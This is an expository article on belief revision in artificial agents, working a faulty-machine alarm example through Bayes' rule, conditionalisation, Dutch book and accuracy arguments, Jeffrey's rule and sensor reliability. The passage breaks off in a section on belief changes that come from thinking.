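# Belief revision in artificial agents: conditionalisation, surprise and unexpected observations

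## What an agent updates: priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Belief revision is how an agent changes its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophy, statistics and artificial intelligence share a standard account of it, in which beliefs are probabilities and a rule combines the old probabilities with what the agent has observed to produce new ones. The rule goes back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. It works best when the agent had allowed for what it observes. Problems arise when the agent had thought the observation close to impossible, had ruled it out, or had never imagined it. The analysis of these cases still starts from the same quantities as the ordinary case.

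An agent here is anything that takes actions, receives observations and keeps an internal state in between, such as a Mars rover or a language model that runs commands on a computer. *The Bayesian Agent* (royf, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, splits such an agent into an inference policy, which determines how the internal state changes when an observation comes in, and an action policy, which determines what the agent does in each state. Inference policies range from keeping no information about the surroundings, as a rock nearly does, to keeping everything the observations can tell the agent about the world.

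An agent that cannot see the state of the world directly usually needs its earlier observations to interpret the latest one. It could store its history, the full sequence of actions and observations so far, but this grows for as long as the agent runs. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so nobody could write down what the agent should do after each. The agent can instead keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given the history. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes this belief as a lossless summary, meaning that an agent that acts on it can do as well as one that consults the whole history. The agent can compute each new belief from the last one, its latest action and the new observation, and forget the rest. This guarantee assumes that the agent's model of the world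 is right. If the model is wrong, the agent may need the forgotten observations to repair it.

### Bayes' rule and the faulty machine

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. When exactly one of a set of possibilities is true, the credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1.

Suppose an agent monitors a machine that may be faulty. Before it listens for the alarm, its credence in a fault, called its prior, is 0.01. It also has two likelihoods, which are probabilities of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.05 if it is not. These need not sum to 1, since they are conditional on different hypotheses. Multiplying the prior of each hypothesis by the likelihood of each observation under it gives a credence for every combination of hypothesis and observation.

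| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| Not faulty | 0.0495 | 0.9405 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.0585 | 0.9415 | 1 |

The bottom row shows each observation's predictive probability, which is the probability the agent assigns to it beforehand, averaged over its hypotheses. For an alarm this is 0.0585, most of which comes from false alarms.

When the alarm sounds, the agent updates its credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the standard response into steps. The agent first sets to zero its credence in every possibility that the observation excludes, here the whole silence column. It then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Dividing 0.0090 and 0.0495 by 0.0585 gives about 0.154 for a fault and 0.846 for no fault. This scaling preserves ratios, so "not faulty" is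 still 5.5 times as probable as "faulty", as it was within the alarm column before the update. Both possibilities include an alarm, so observing one gives no reason to change their ratio.

For a hypothesis H and an observation E, the same calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the conditional probability of H given E, and the denominator is the predictive probability of E. For an alarm, the rule gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0585, or about 0.154. For silence, it gives 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.9415, or about 0.0011. These are the posteriors, the agent's probabilities for H after each observation.

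Bayes' rule is a theorem about the probabilities an agent holds at one moment. Conditionalisation is a rule for changing them: on learning E, the agent should adopt its old conditional probability P(H | E) as its new credence in H. An agent could accept the theorem and still reject conditionalisation, so conditionalisation needs separate arguments. The usual ones are based on avoiding guaranteed betting losses and on accuracy.

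The posterior of 0.154, which many people find low for an alarm that catches nine faults in ten, reflects the fact that working machines outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than true ones. The alarm multiplies the credence in a fault by about 15, which is the likelihood 0.9 divided by the predictive probability 0.0585. Credence in a hypothesis rises when the observation was more probable on that hypothesis than overall, and it rises by the largest factor when the observation was rare overall but probable on the hypothesis. Rarity alone does not raise the credence. If the alarm sounded with probability 0.05 whether or not the machine was faulty, it would be about as rare but would leave the credence at 0.01.

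The prior also includes the agent's assumptions about how its observations are related. A commenter on royf's post gives an example in which someone draws three jellybeans from a bowl of red and white ones, and all three are red. If the bowl started with ten of each colour, the chance that the next bean is red falls to 7/17. If someone filled the bowl by choosing red or white at random for each bean, the chance stays at 1/2. If the proportion of red was unknown, with every proportion equally likely, it rises to 4/5. All three answers come from conditionalising correctly on the same evidence. Judging whether an agent has updated well therefore requires either knowing what it assumed beforehand or finding a test that works for any prior.

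### The posteriors average back to the prior

One such test comes from weighting each posterior by the predictive probability of the observation that leads to it:

0.0585 × 0.1538 + 0.9415 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01

The average of the posteriors, weighted by the predictive probabilities of alarm and silence, always equals the prior. This is because the credence in a fault is the credence in "fault and alarm" plus the credence in "fault and silence", and each of those is the predictive probability of the observation times the posterior given that observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives the result in three lines and gives it that name. Statisticians call it the martingale property, meaning that the present credence equals the expected future credence.

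An agent that updates by conditionalisation cannot expect its credence to rise or fall on average. If it expects its credence in a fault to average 0.05 after the next check, its credence should already be 0.05, not 0.01. For the same reason, it cannot expect an investigation to confirm a theory on average. If an alarm is evidence for a fault, the absence of an alarm must be evidence against one.

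An agent can satisfy the martingale property and still predict the direction in which its credence will change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) states the property correctly as a formula, but its informal gloss, that the direction of belief updates should not be predictable in advance, is too strong. The monitoring agent can be 94% sure that its credence is about to fall. Its expected change is still zero because the likely fall is about 0.009 and the unlikely rise about 0.144, and each multiplied by its probability comes to 0.0084. Likewise, an agent that hears nothing day after day will lower its credence in small steps, and this steady drift is no sign of a fault in its updating.

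Large changes in credence after rare observations are therefore legitimate, provided the observations really are rare. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) observe in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian can go from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time. The monitoring agent can, by its own probabilities, reach certainty of a fault at most once in a hundred times. To make this measurable, Augenblick and Rabin define movement as the squared change in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the alarm example both are about 0.0013. An alarm raises the agent's uncertainty from 0.0099 to 0.13, but silence lowers it and is so much more common that uncertainty falls on average.

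This test is useful because the judge need not know the right likelihoods, or even the right answer. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters changed their minds too much for what they learned, with about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. A single sequence of credences is much weaker evidence, because even an agent that updates correctly will sometimes meet a string of misleading observations.

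All these averages use the agent's own probabilities. An observer who already knows that the machine is faulty has information the agent lacks, and so will expect the agent's credence to rise, to about 0.139 on average after one check.

### Repeated observations and a changing world

When observations arrive one after another, each posterior becomes the prior for the next update. After one alarm, the monitoring agent's credence in a fault is 0.154, and its predictive probability for a second alarm has risen from 0.0585 to about 0.181. If the second alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 0.9 × 0.154 / 0.181, or about 0.77, and a third alarm raises it to 0.98. With a fixed hypothesis and this kind of evidence, the order of the observations makes no difference, so an alarm followed by silence leaves the credence at about 0.019, as does silence followed by an alarm.

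*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) writes the sequential rule as a prior multiplied by one likelihood per observation, and states that this is valid only if the outcomes are independent of one another once the hypothesis and the experiment are fixed. This is a substantial assumption. Suppose the alarm sticks, so that once it has sounded it keeps sounding whatever the state of the machine. The second and third alarms then carry no information, so the right credence stays at 0.154, but an agent that multiplies in their likelihoods anyway becomes 98% confident in a fault on the strength of one observation. The mistake is hard to spot because every step of the arithmetic is correct.

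The other assumption so far is that the machine does not change between checks. If it can, the agent has to do something before it looks again. In *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, belief maintenance alternates between prediction and correction. The prediction step carries the old belief forward through the agent's model of how the world moves:

predicted credence in a new state = sum over old states of P(new state | old state, action) × old credence

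The correction step is Bayes' rule, with the predicted credence as the prior.

Suppose a sound machine develops a fault between checks with probability 0.002, and faults do not repair themselves. After a silent check, the agent's credence in a fault is 0.0011. Prediction raises it to about 0.0031 before the next check, though the agent has observed nothing new. If the alarm then sounds, the posterior is 0.052. An agent that skipped the prediction step would arrive at 0.019, less than half as much, because it would ignore the chance that a fault had developed since the silent check.

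The agent's own actions enter at the same point. If it orders a repair that succeeds nine times in ten, its credence in a fault should fall from 0.154 to 0.0154 before any new observation arrives. This is consistent with the martingale property, which rules out predictable changes in credence only for a fixed proposition. "The machine is faulty on Monday" and "the machine is faulty on Tuesday" are different propositions, and the repair affects whether the second is true without being evidence about the first.

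### Specified and learned agents

The monitoring agent is a specified agent. Its designer wrote down the prior, the likelihoods and the update rule, so anyone can check the calculations. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want more systems to include a component like this. They propose a controller that holds, for example, a credence that a piece of code will pass its tests. The controller updates that credence on reports from language models and other tools, and requests another report only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The models need not be Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that the controller's likelihoods may be wrong and that repeated tool calls may give correlated evidence, the same problem as with the stuck alarm.

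A learned agent acquires its way of updating in training, not from a rule written in its code. It may have no explicit beliefs. Papamarkou and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning methods, which train an agent by reward, keep no distribution over hypotheses. Yet training can produce Bayesian behaviour that nobody programmed, and Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. Training repeatedly picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to predict that sequence better. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what came next. The predictor with the lowest average penalty weights every task by its posterior given the sequence so far. A network trained on coins of every possible bias should therefore, after three heads, put the chance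 of a fourth at 4/5, the same answer as for the bowl of unknown proportions. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that recurrent networks trained in this way came to behave almost indistinguishably from Bayes-optimal agents.

That result requires a network flexible enough to represent the ideal predictor and training that runs to completion. Genewein and colleagues note that large models may fall short of this ideal because of limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation, or inputs unlike those in training. The last matters most for unexpected observations, because the argument from training gives the least assurance about inputs unlike the training data. Filbry and colleagues find that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt, but come much closer to following it when they can reason at length and run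 code.

One can find out what rule a learned agent follows by asking it for probabilities, watching what it does, or examining its internal workings. *Physical AI* cautions that calling an internal vector a belief does not make it a probability, so the claim needs a test. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the experimenters trained a language model on text with a hidden state that took one of eight values, then tried to read an ideal observer's posterior out of the model's activations with a linear map. The best layer accounted for about half of the variance (R² = 0.49), and the map picked the true state 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer. The activations therefore contain something like a posterior, in a noisy form. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set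 of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives algorithms for extracting that model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts. The extracted model shows what the agent expects, which one needs to know before calling an observation a surprise to it.

Anyone who specifies an update rule, or judges a learned one, needs to decide how the agent should update its credences, and its objective if that is also learned. They also need to decide what the agent should do after an observation it did not expect, and whether a plan or specification may combine values computed before an observation with values computed after it.

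## Choosing conditionalisation as the update rule

Suppose the monitoring agent hears the alarm and moves its credence in a fault to 0.10 instead of 0.154. It is now certain of the alarm, 10% confident that there is a fault and 90% confident that there is none. These credences obey the laws of probability, as its earlier ones did, so the move does not violate Bayes' theorem. Ruling it out requires conditionalisation as a further premise. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed this out in 1967 and called the premise the "dynamic assumption".

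### The Lewis–Teller Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee the agent a loss. David Lewis found one that works against any agent with a settled plan to depart from conditionalisation. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with full credit to Lewis, according to Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*. The bookmaker knows the agent's plan but knows no more about the machine than the agent does.

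The agent plans to move to 0.10 if the alarm sounds. The bookmaker offers three bets.

1. Before the check, the agent pays £153.85 for a bet that returns £1,000 if the machine is faulty. The bet is conditional on an alarm, so the bookmaker refunds the price if there is silence. The agent finds this fair, because its credence in a fault given an alarm is 0.15385.
2. Also before the check, the agent pays £3.15 for a side bet that returns £53.85 if the alarm sounds. This is fair too, since 0.0585 × £53.85 = £3.15.
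3. If the alarm sounds, the bookmaker buys back the first bet for £100. The agent's credence in a fault is now 0.10, so it accepts.

| | Alarm, faulty | Alarm, not faulty | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | +£846.15 | −£153.85 | £0 |
| Buy-back | −£900.00 | +£100.00 | £0 |
| Side bet | +£50.70 | +£50.70 | −£3.15 |
| Total | −£3.15 | −£3.15 | −£3.15 |

The agent loses £3.15 whatever happens, or about £0.003 per pound staked. Without the side bet, it would lose £53.85 after an alarm and break even after silence. The side bet spreads that loss over both outcomes. In general, the sure loss per unit staked is the predictive probability of the observation multiplied by the gap between the old conditional credence and the planned one. If the agent's planned credence were too high, say 0.25, it would sell the conditional bet first and buy it back at a higher price.

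The Dutch book argument would give little reason to choose conditionalisation if agents that conditionalise were open to a Dutch book too. Brian Skyrms showed in 1987 that no bookmaker in this position can build one against an agent that has coherent credences and conditionalises.

An agent can be certain to lose money without being at fault. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes an agent that pays 60 cents for a dollar bet on some proposition. Genuine evidence then lowers its credence to 0.4, and it pays 60 cents for a dollar bet against the proposition. It has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed return of $1, but it has done nothing wrong, because nobody could have known beforehand that the evidence would go that way. The Lewis–Teller book is damaging because the bookmaker can plan it in advance using only the information the agent has. Gallow also notes that an agent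 that picks its new credences at random avoids the book, because the bookmaker cannot predict them. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a rational agent follows some rule.

In *Against Conditionalization* (1990), Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos attacked the betting argument. An agent that foresees the whole series of bets can decline it, whatever its credences, so the existence of the series does not show that the credences are at fault. Rescorla reports a broader worry that being open to exploitation is a practical defect, and that showing a defect in the beliefs takes more argument. This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a complete case for conditionalisation.

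An agent that doesn't plan to conditionalise can lose money even if nobody offers it a bet. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs, 2018) describes a theorem that Peter Brown proved in 1976. Whatever decision the agent will face after the evidence comes in, planning to conditionalise has at least as high an expected utility, by its present credences, as any other plan. For every rival plan, there is some decision on which the rival has a strictly lower expected utility. Suppose an alarm sounds, and conditionalising gives the agent a credence of 0.154 that a machine is faulty, while a rival rule gives 0.10. An unrepaired fault costs £1,000, and a repair, which always works, costs £120. At 0.154 the agent repairs the machine, since leaving it would cost £154 on average. At 0.10 the agent leaves it, which by its own earlier probabilities wastes an average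 of £34 every time the alarm sounds.

### The argument from accuracy

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) gave an argument that has nothing to do with money. It treats a credence as an estimate of the truth, where the truth is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and it asks which update plan the agent should expect to bring its credences closest to the truth. One measure of distance is the Brier score, the squared difference between credence and truth, where lower is better. Given an alarm, the agent's old conditional probabilities imply this expected score for a new credence x in a fault:

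0.154 × (1 − x)² + 0.846 × x² = 0.130 + (x − 0.154)²

The expected score is lowest at x = 0.154. Moving to 0.10 raises it from 0.130 to 0.133, an increase of 0.0029. Before the check, the agent gives an alarm a probability of only 0.0585, so planning to move to 0.10 after an alarm raises the expected score by about 0.00017.

The result depends heavily on how one measures accuracy. Greaves and Wallace require a strictly proper measure, on which any coherent set of credences has a better expected score, by its own probabilities, than any alternative. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain distance between credence and truth is not. If that distance is the measure, the agent should respond to the alarm by dropping its credence in a fault to 0, because this has an expected error of 0.154, while a credence of 0.154 has an expected error of 0.26. The requirement is reasonable, because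 a measure is a poor guide to accuracy if an agent can expect to score best by becoming certain of whatever it thinks more likely.

The argument also uses the agent's prior to judge the agent's plans, and Pettigrew and Briggs ask why the prior should be the standard. Their own argument doesn't judge plans by the prior. They score a strategy, which consists of a prior and a plan for updating on each possible observation, by adding the inaccuracy of the prior to that of the posterior the plan produces. They prove that for every strategy that fails to conditionalise, some conditionalising strategy is more accurate in every possible state of the world.

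The alarm example shows how a sure gain is possible. Suppose the agent's credences are 0.009 in "fault and alarm", 0.0585 in an alarm, and a planned 0.10 in a fault once the alarm has sounded. Changing them to 0.0075, 0.05865 and 0.1015 improves their total Brier score in all three possible cases, which are an alarm with a fault, an alarm without a fault, and silence. The gain is only a few millionths, but it requires no assumption about which state is likely. The adjusted credences still do not fit conditionalisation exactly, but the theorem guarantees that some strategy that does fit also beats the original in all three cases.

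Part of Pettigrew and Briggs's published theorem is wrong, namely the claim that no other strategy does at least as well as a coherent, conditionalising one in every state and better in some. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gives a counterexample in which the agent assigns one possible observation a credence of 0. The definition of a conditionalising plan then allows any response to that observation. An agent that had ruled out an alarm could hear one, become certain that it had heard silence, and still count as conditionalising. A more sensible plan does better if the alarm sounds and equally well otherwise. Nielsen proves corrected theorems that can still support an argument for conditionalisation, but the counterexample shows that the rule needs every possible observation to have positive probability.

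The betting argument and the accuracy arguments are both about plans. They show that something is wrong with holding this prior together with this plan, which the agent could fix by changing either. Pettigrew and Briggs compare the agent to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them to a friend at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying them would have been better, but changing one's mind is not irrational. Getting from a plan to an actual update takes a further premise, for instance that the agent should carry out its plans when nothing unforeseen has happened. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) argues more directly that an agent that has learned E should choose the credences with the best expected accuracy, using its old probabilities but summing only over the possibilities in which E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of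 Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that, for a strictly proper measure, the best choice is then the old credences conditional on E. The gap between plan and update hardly matters for a specified agent, because its designer fixes the prior and the update rule together before any observation, and the theorems about plans cover that choice.

Some philosophers reject the premises. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, holds that an agent's earlier and later selves are rationally related much as two different people are, so no rule, including conditionalisation, can require them to agree. Pettigrew and Briggs reply that it is better to be accurate over a lifetime than not, but admit they do not know how to settle the dispute. Anyone responsible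 for an agent's performance over a whole deployment already has a reason to care about its total accuracy over that period.

### What both arguments assume

In their original forms, the arguments assume that the agent knows which observations it might make, and that it will make exactly one of them and learn nothing else. They also assume that each possible observation has positive probability, and that the agent becomes certain of what it observed and is right about it. The agent must also forget nothing and be uncertain only about what the world is like, not about where or when in the world it is.

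The possible observations have to form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Suppose one of three machines, A, B and C, is faulty, and the agent gives each a credence of 1/3. A technician will name one sound machine out of B and C. Whether the agent hears "B is sound" or "C is sound", conditionalising on that proposition raises its credence in A to 1/2. The agent will therefore sell a bet on A now at 1/3, buy it back later at 1/2, and lose 1/6 of the stake for certain. The two propositions overlap, because both are true if A is faulty. Gallow shows that with overlapping evidence, an agent that conditionalises is open to a Dutch book, and one that departs from the rule can be safe.

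The usual remedy is to conditionalise on the fuller proposition that the technician *reported* that B is sound. The two possible reports form a partition, and if the technician chooses at random when both machines are sound, the agent's credence in A stays at 1/3. This remedy requires the agent to have probabilities for what it might be told as well as for the machines. Gallow points out that an agent may have no way of representing what it learns. The bookmaker then has no list of possible observations to plan around, and the Dutch book argument does not establish how the agent should respond. The same holds for evidence that the agent did not foresee.

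Rescorla has removed two of the other assumptions. He used Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability to extend the Dutch book theorem and its converse to observations of probability zero, such as an exact temperature on a continuous scale. His separate 2020 argument covers agents that become certain of something false. An agent whose evidence leaves it uncertain about what it observed needs a different rule.

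Memory loss is harder for conditionalisation to accommodate. In a 2003 story by Frank Arntzenius, the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller arrives by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). At the gate they replace any memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains. A traveller who knows this and sees the mountains on the way is certain of heads. Once inside, she still remembers mountains, but she would remember them whichever way the coin had landed, so her credence in heads should fall to 1/2. Conditionalisation would keep it at 1. She has forgotten nothing, but the possibility that her memory was replaced is enough to lower her credence. An artificial agent faces the same problem when it relies on a log that somebody else may have rewritten.

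Conditionalisation has a simpler problem with self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world, because it never lowers a credence of 1. An agent that is certain at nine o'clock that it is nine can never come to believe that it is ten by conditionalising. Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Schwarz have both argued that the rule needs amending for such beliefs. In Schwarz's version (2012), the agent first moves each possibility forward to the next time it receives information, then conditionalises, much as the monitoring agent predicts before it corrects.

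That works well for clocks, but it does not settle cases that combine self-location with forgetting. In Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a subject once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. Philosophers still disagree about whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Software that runs in several copies, or restarts from a saved state, raises the further question of which earlier credences count as its own.

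### When an agent should trust its later credences

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle (1984) relates an agent's present credences to its own future ones. For any hypothesis H:

P(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r

The monitoring agent should now be 15.4% confident of a fault, on the supposition that it will be 15.4% confident of one after the check. Averaging over the possible later confidence levels gives the martingale property. An agent satisfies Reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalise on true evidence from a partition and forget nothing.

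Reflection fails if the agent has reason to distrust the process that will produce its later credences. Suppose a software bug has a 2% chance of setting the agent's credence in a fault to 0.9, whether or not the machine is faulty. On the supposition that its credence will be 0.9, the agent should attribute this to the bug and keep its present credence of 0.01. Its expected later credence is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.028, so the martingale property fails too, even though the agent's present credences are reasonable. Reflection also fails for the Shangri-La traveller, who knows on the mountain path that her credence will soon fall to 1/2 but is right to keep it at 1 for now.

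This is awkward for the betting argument, because van Fraassen proved a Dutch book theorem for Reflection as well. Rescorla reports that some philosophers concluded that all Dutch books spread over time are suspect, while others looked for a difference between the two arguments. A plausible difference is that an agent that plans to depart from conditionalisation is choosing its own loss, whereas one that violates Reflection may only be predicting a malfunction. In the second case, the remedy is to repair the software or guard against the malfunction, and it would be a mistake to raise the present credence to 0.028.

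*Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew 2020) uses a weaker requirement, that the prior be a weighted average of the agent's possible posteriors. Any weights are allowed, provided they are the same for every proposition. An agent that breaks this requirement faces a Dutch book, and some alternative set of credences is certain to be more accurate.

In the alarm example, the requirement is enough to yield conditionalisation. The agent is certain of an alarm in one possible posterior and certain of silence in the other. The weighted average of the two must match the agent's prior credence of 0.0585 in an alarm, so the alarm posterior must have weight 0.0585. Only that posterior gives any credence to "fault and alarm", which has a prior of 0.009. The alarm posterior's credence in a fault must therefore be 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 0.154. The derivation requires only that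 the agent becomes certain the alarm sounded, whether or not it did, which is how Pettigrew recovers Rescorla's result about false certainties.

### A weaker condition that avoids a certain loss

The derivation relies on the agent having credences, and taking bets, about the alarm as well as the fault. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani consider a bookmaker who may offer a bet after each piece of news, but only on the underlying state, here whether the machine is faulty. They prove that an agent avoids a guaranteed loss if and only if its beliefs are forward-consistent, which means that, wherever Bayes' rule applies, each new belief follows from the last by that rule under *some* set of likelihoods, possibly wrong ones. An equivalent condition is that each belief is a weighted average of the beliefs that could come next.

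The agent that plans to move to 0.10 passes this test because its prior of 0.01 lies between 0.10, its probability after an alarm, and 0.0011, its probability after silence. It behaves exactly like an agent that conditionalises but thinks that a sound machine sets off the alarm 8.2% of the time instead of 5%. The bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from it without bets that depend on the alarm, such as the refund clause and the side bet in the Lewis–Teller book.

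A bookmaker can still expect to profit. Suppose the alarm's actual probability of sounding is 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.05 if it is not. Before the check, the agent pays £6.50 for a bet that returns £650 if the machine is faulty. If the alarm sounds, the agent accepts £100 for a promise to pay £1,000 if the machine is faulty. Both prices are fair by its credences at the time. If the machine is faulty, the agent gains £643.50 on the first bet and loses an average of £810 on the second. If the machine is not faulty, it loses £6.50 on the first and gains an average of £5 on the second. The agent might gain on a single check, but it loses on average whether or not the machine is faulty.

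Catonini and Lanzani prove that wrong likelihoods always leave an agent open to losses of this kind. To avoid these losses, the agent must use the correct likelihoods and derive all its beliefs from one prior, together with an ordered list of fallback priors for anything the first one rules out. The result also applies to groups. If many agents watch similar machines and start from different priors, the group can lose on average in every state, even though each member updates correctly from its own prior.

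Checking the direction and range of an agent's updates is therefore a weak test. If the prior lies between the possible posteriors, the agent avoids a guaranteed loss on bets about the hypothesis, but its likelihoods could still be wrong. To test them, an evaluator has to ask the agent how probable it thinks each observation is and compare the answers with how often those observations occur.

### When to use plain conditionalisation

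Plain conditionalisation is the right choice if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Can the designer list the possible observations so that exactly one of them will be everything the agent learns? If a report can be selective, the list should say who reported what.
2. Does the prior give every observation on the list a positive probability?
3. Does the agent become certain of the observation? A noisy sensor is acceptable if the agent conditionalises on "the sensor reported an alarm" and the likelihoods allow for the noise.
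4. Does the agent keep its past evidence, or a belief that summarises it, where nobody could have altered it?
5. Do the hypotheses carry dates and names, such as "machine 4 is faulty on Monday", and does the agent know what time it is and which copy it is?
6. Are the likelihoods close to the real frequencies, including any dependence between observations?
7. Will only evidence, and no bug or outside interference, change the agent's credences between now and the update?

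## Updating on uncertain, unreliable or outdated information

Conditionalising on an alarm makes the agent certain that the alarm sounded. But in a noisy factory, the monitoring agent might hear a faint sound that leaves it 70% confident of an alarm. Conditionalising on the alarm would then make it too confident, and it may have no proposition describing the sound to conditionalise on instead.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. An experience changes the agent's credences in the members of some partition E₁, …, Eₙ to new values x₁, …, xₙ. The agent then sets its credence in any hypothesis H as follows:

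P_new(H) = P_old(H | E₁) × x₁ + … + P_old(H | Eₙ) × xₙ

This is Jeffrey conditionalisation. With alarm and silence as the partition, the new credence in a fault is

0.7 × 0.1538 + 0.3 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.108

If the agent were certain of the alarm, the second term would vanish and the rule would give 0.154, as plain conditionalisation does.

The rule assumes that the experience does not change the agent's conditional credences. This assumption fails if the agent also heard grinding, which is evidence of a fault whether or not the alarm sounded. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues for relaxing the assumption when an agent learns that something is true and also changes its view of what made it true. If heat and vibration can both set off the alarm, and the pitch of the sound suggests heat, the agent's credence in a fault given an alarm may need to change too. A designer who foresees this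 can use a finer partition, with separate entries for the two kinds of alarm.

### Final credences and sensor reliability

The 70% in Jeffrey's formula has to be the agent's final credence in an alarm, after allowing for how rare alarms are. A sensor's reliability is easily mistaken for this number. Suppose a microphone is right 70% of the time, so it reports an alarm with probability 0.7 if there is one and 0.3 if there isn't. An agent with a model of this microphone conditionalises on the raw report. Since alarms are rare, most such reports are false, so the agent's credence in an alarm rises only from 0.0585 to 0.127, and its credence in a fault rises to 0.020. Putting 0.7 into Jeffrey's formula would make the credence in a fault more than five times as high.

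A much better microphone would justify the 70%. If it reported 75% of real alarms and falsely reported an alarm in 2% of silences, conditionalising on its report would give a credence of 0.70 in an alarm and 0.108 in a fault, the same values that Jeffrey's rule gives.

The order of experiences can also matter. Suppose one sound leaves the agent 70% confident of an alarm and another leaves it 40% confident. If the 40% comes last, the agent's credence in a fault ends at 0.062, and if the 70% comes last, it ends at 0.108. The order dependence is harmless when each figure already reflects all earlier evidence. But if a sensor module produces these figures without access to the agent's other evidence, updating on them will erase that evidence.

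Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern (1998), in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, report Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl's remedy of recording how strongly each observation favours one possibility over another. Raising the probability of an alarm from 0.0585 to 0.7 multiplies its odds by about 38, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.4 multiplies them by about 0.29. Applying both multipliers gives the same result in either order.

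### Schwarz's robot

Jeffrey's rule does not determine which partition an experience affects or what the new credences should be. Rudolf Carnap raised this in his correspondence with Jeffrey in 1957, and philosophers call it the input problem. Giving each type of experience a fixed multiplier for the odds does not solve it, because this can count the same evidence twice. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, gives the example of a tablecloth in a dim room. A first look raises the credence that the cloth is green from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. A second look from the same spot gives almost no new information, but the same multiplier would raise the credence to 0.84.

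Schwarz considers how to design a robot whose camera signal is ambiguous, because a small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a large one further away. The robot can combine each new signal with what it has already learned if it stores the probability of each signal given each arrangement of cubes and applies Bayes' rule. This works better than setting its new credences to the frequencies with which each arrangement accompanies the signal, which would erase what it had learned before. Better still, the robot can hold credences about the signals themselves, so that it can learn how its sensors behave and expect the same signal when it looks again.

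In Schwarz's example, the robot starts with a credence of 1/3 in each possible colour of the cloth (red, green or blue). The signal it receives has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue, so the robot's credence in green rises to 1/2. If the robot treated a second, identical signal as independent, that credence would rise to 2/3. But it expects the same signal again whatever the colour, so its credence stays close to 1/2.

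The robot doesn't need to understand electronics for this. Its database can label the signals "A", "B" and "C", provided it has probabilities that connect the labels to the world. When it conditionalises on a label, its credences about the cloth change as Jeffrey's rule prescribes, with the new values calculated instead of stipulated. Schwarz acknowledges that this depends on sensible priors and that the exact calculation is often intractable. A practical system might use a sensory module that passes on only its best guess, which the rest of the agent should then treat as a report with an error rate.

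### Belief changes from thinking, and radical probabilism

An agent can also change its beliefs without receiving any signal. Suppose it has stored a thousand temperature readings and is 30% confident that their average exceeds a safety limit. It then calculates the average and becomes nearly certain that the limit is exceeded. The readings already implied the answer, so a perfectly coherent agent would have known it as soon as it stored them. Conditionalisation gives no guidance to an agent that has to work the answer out.

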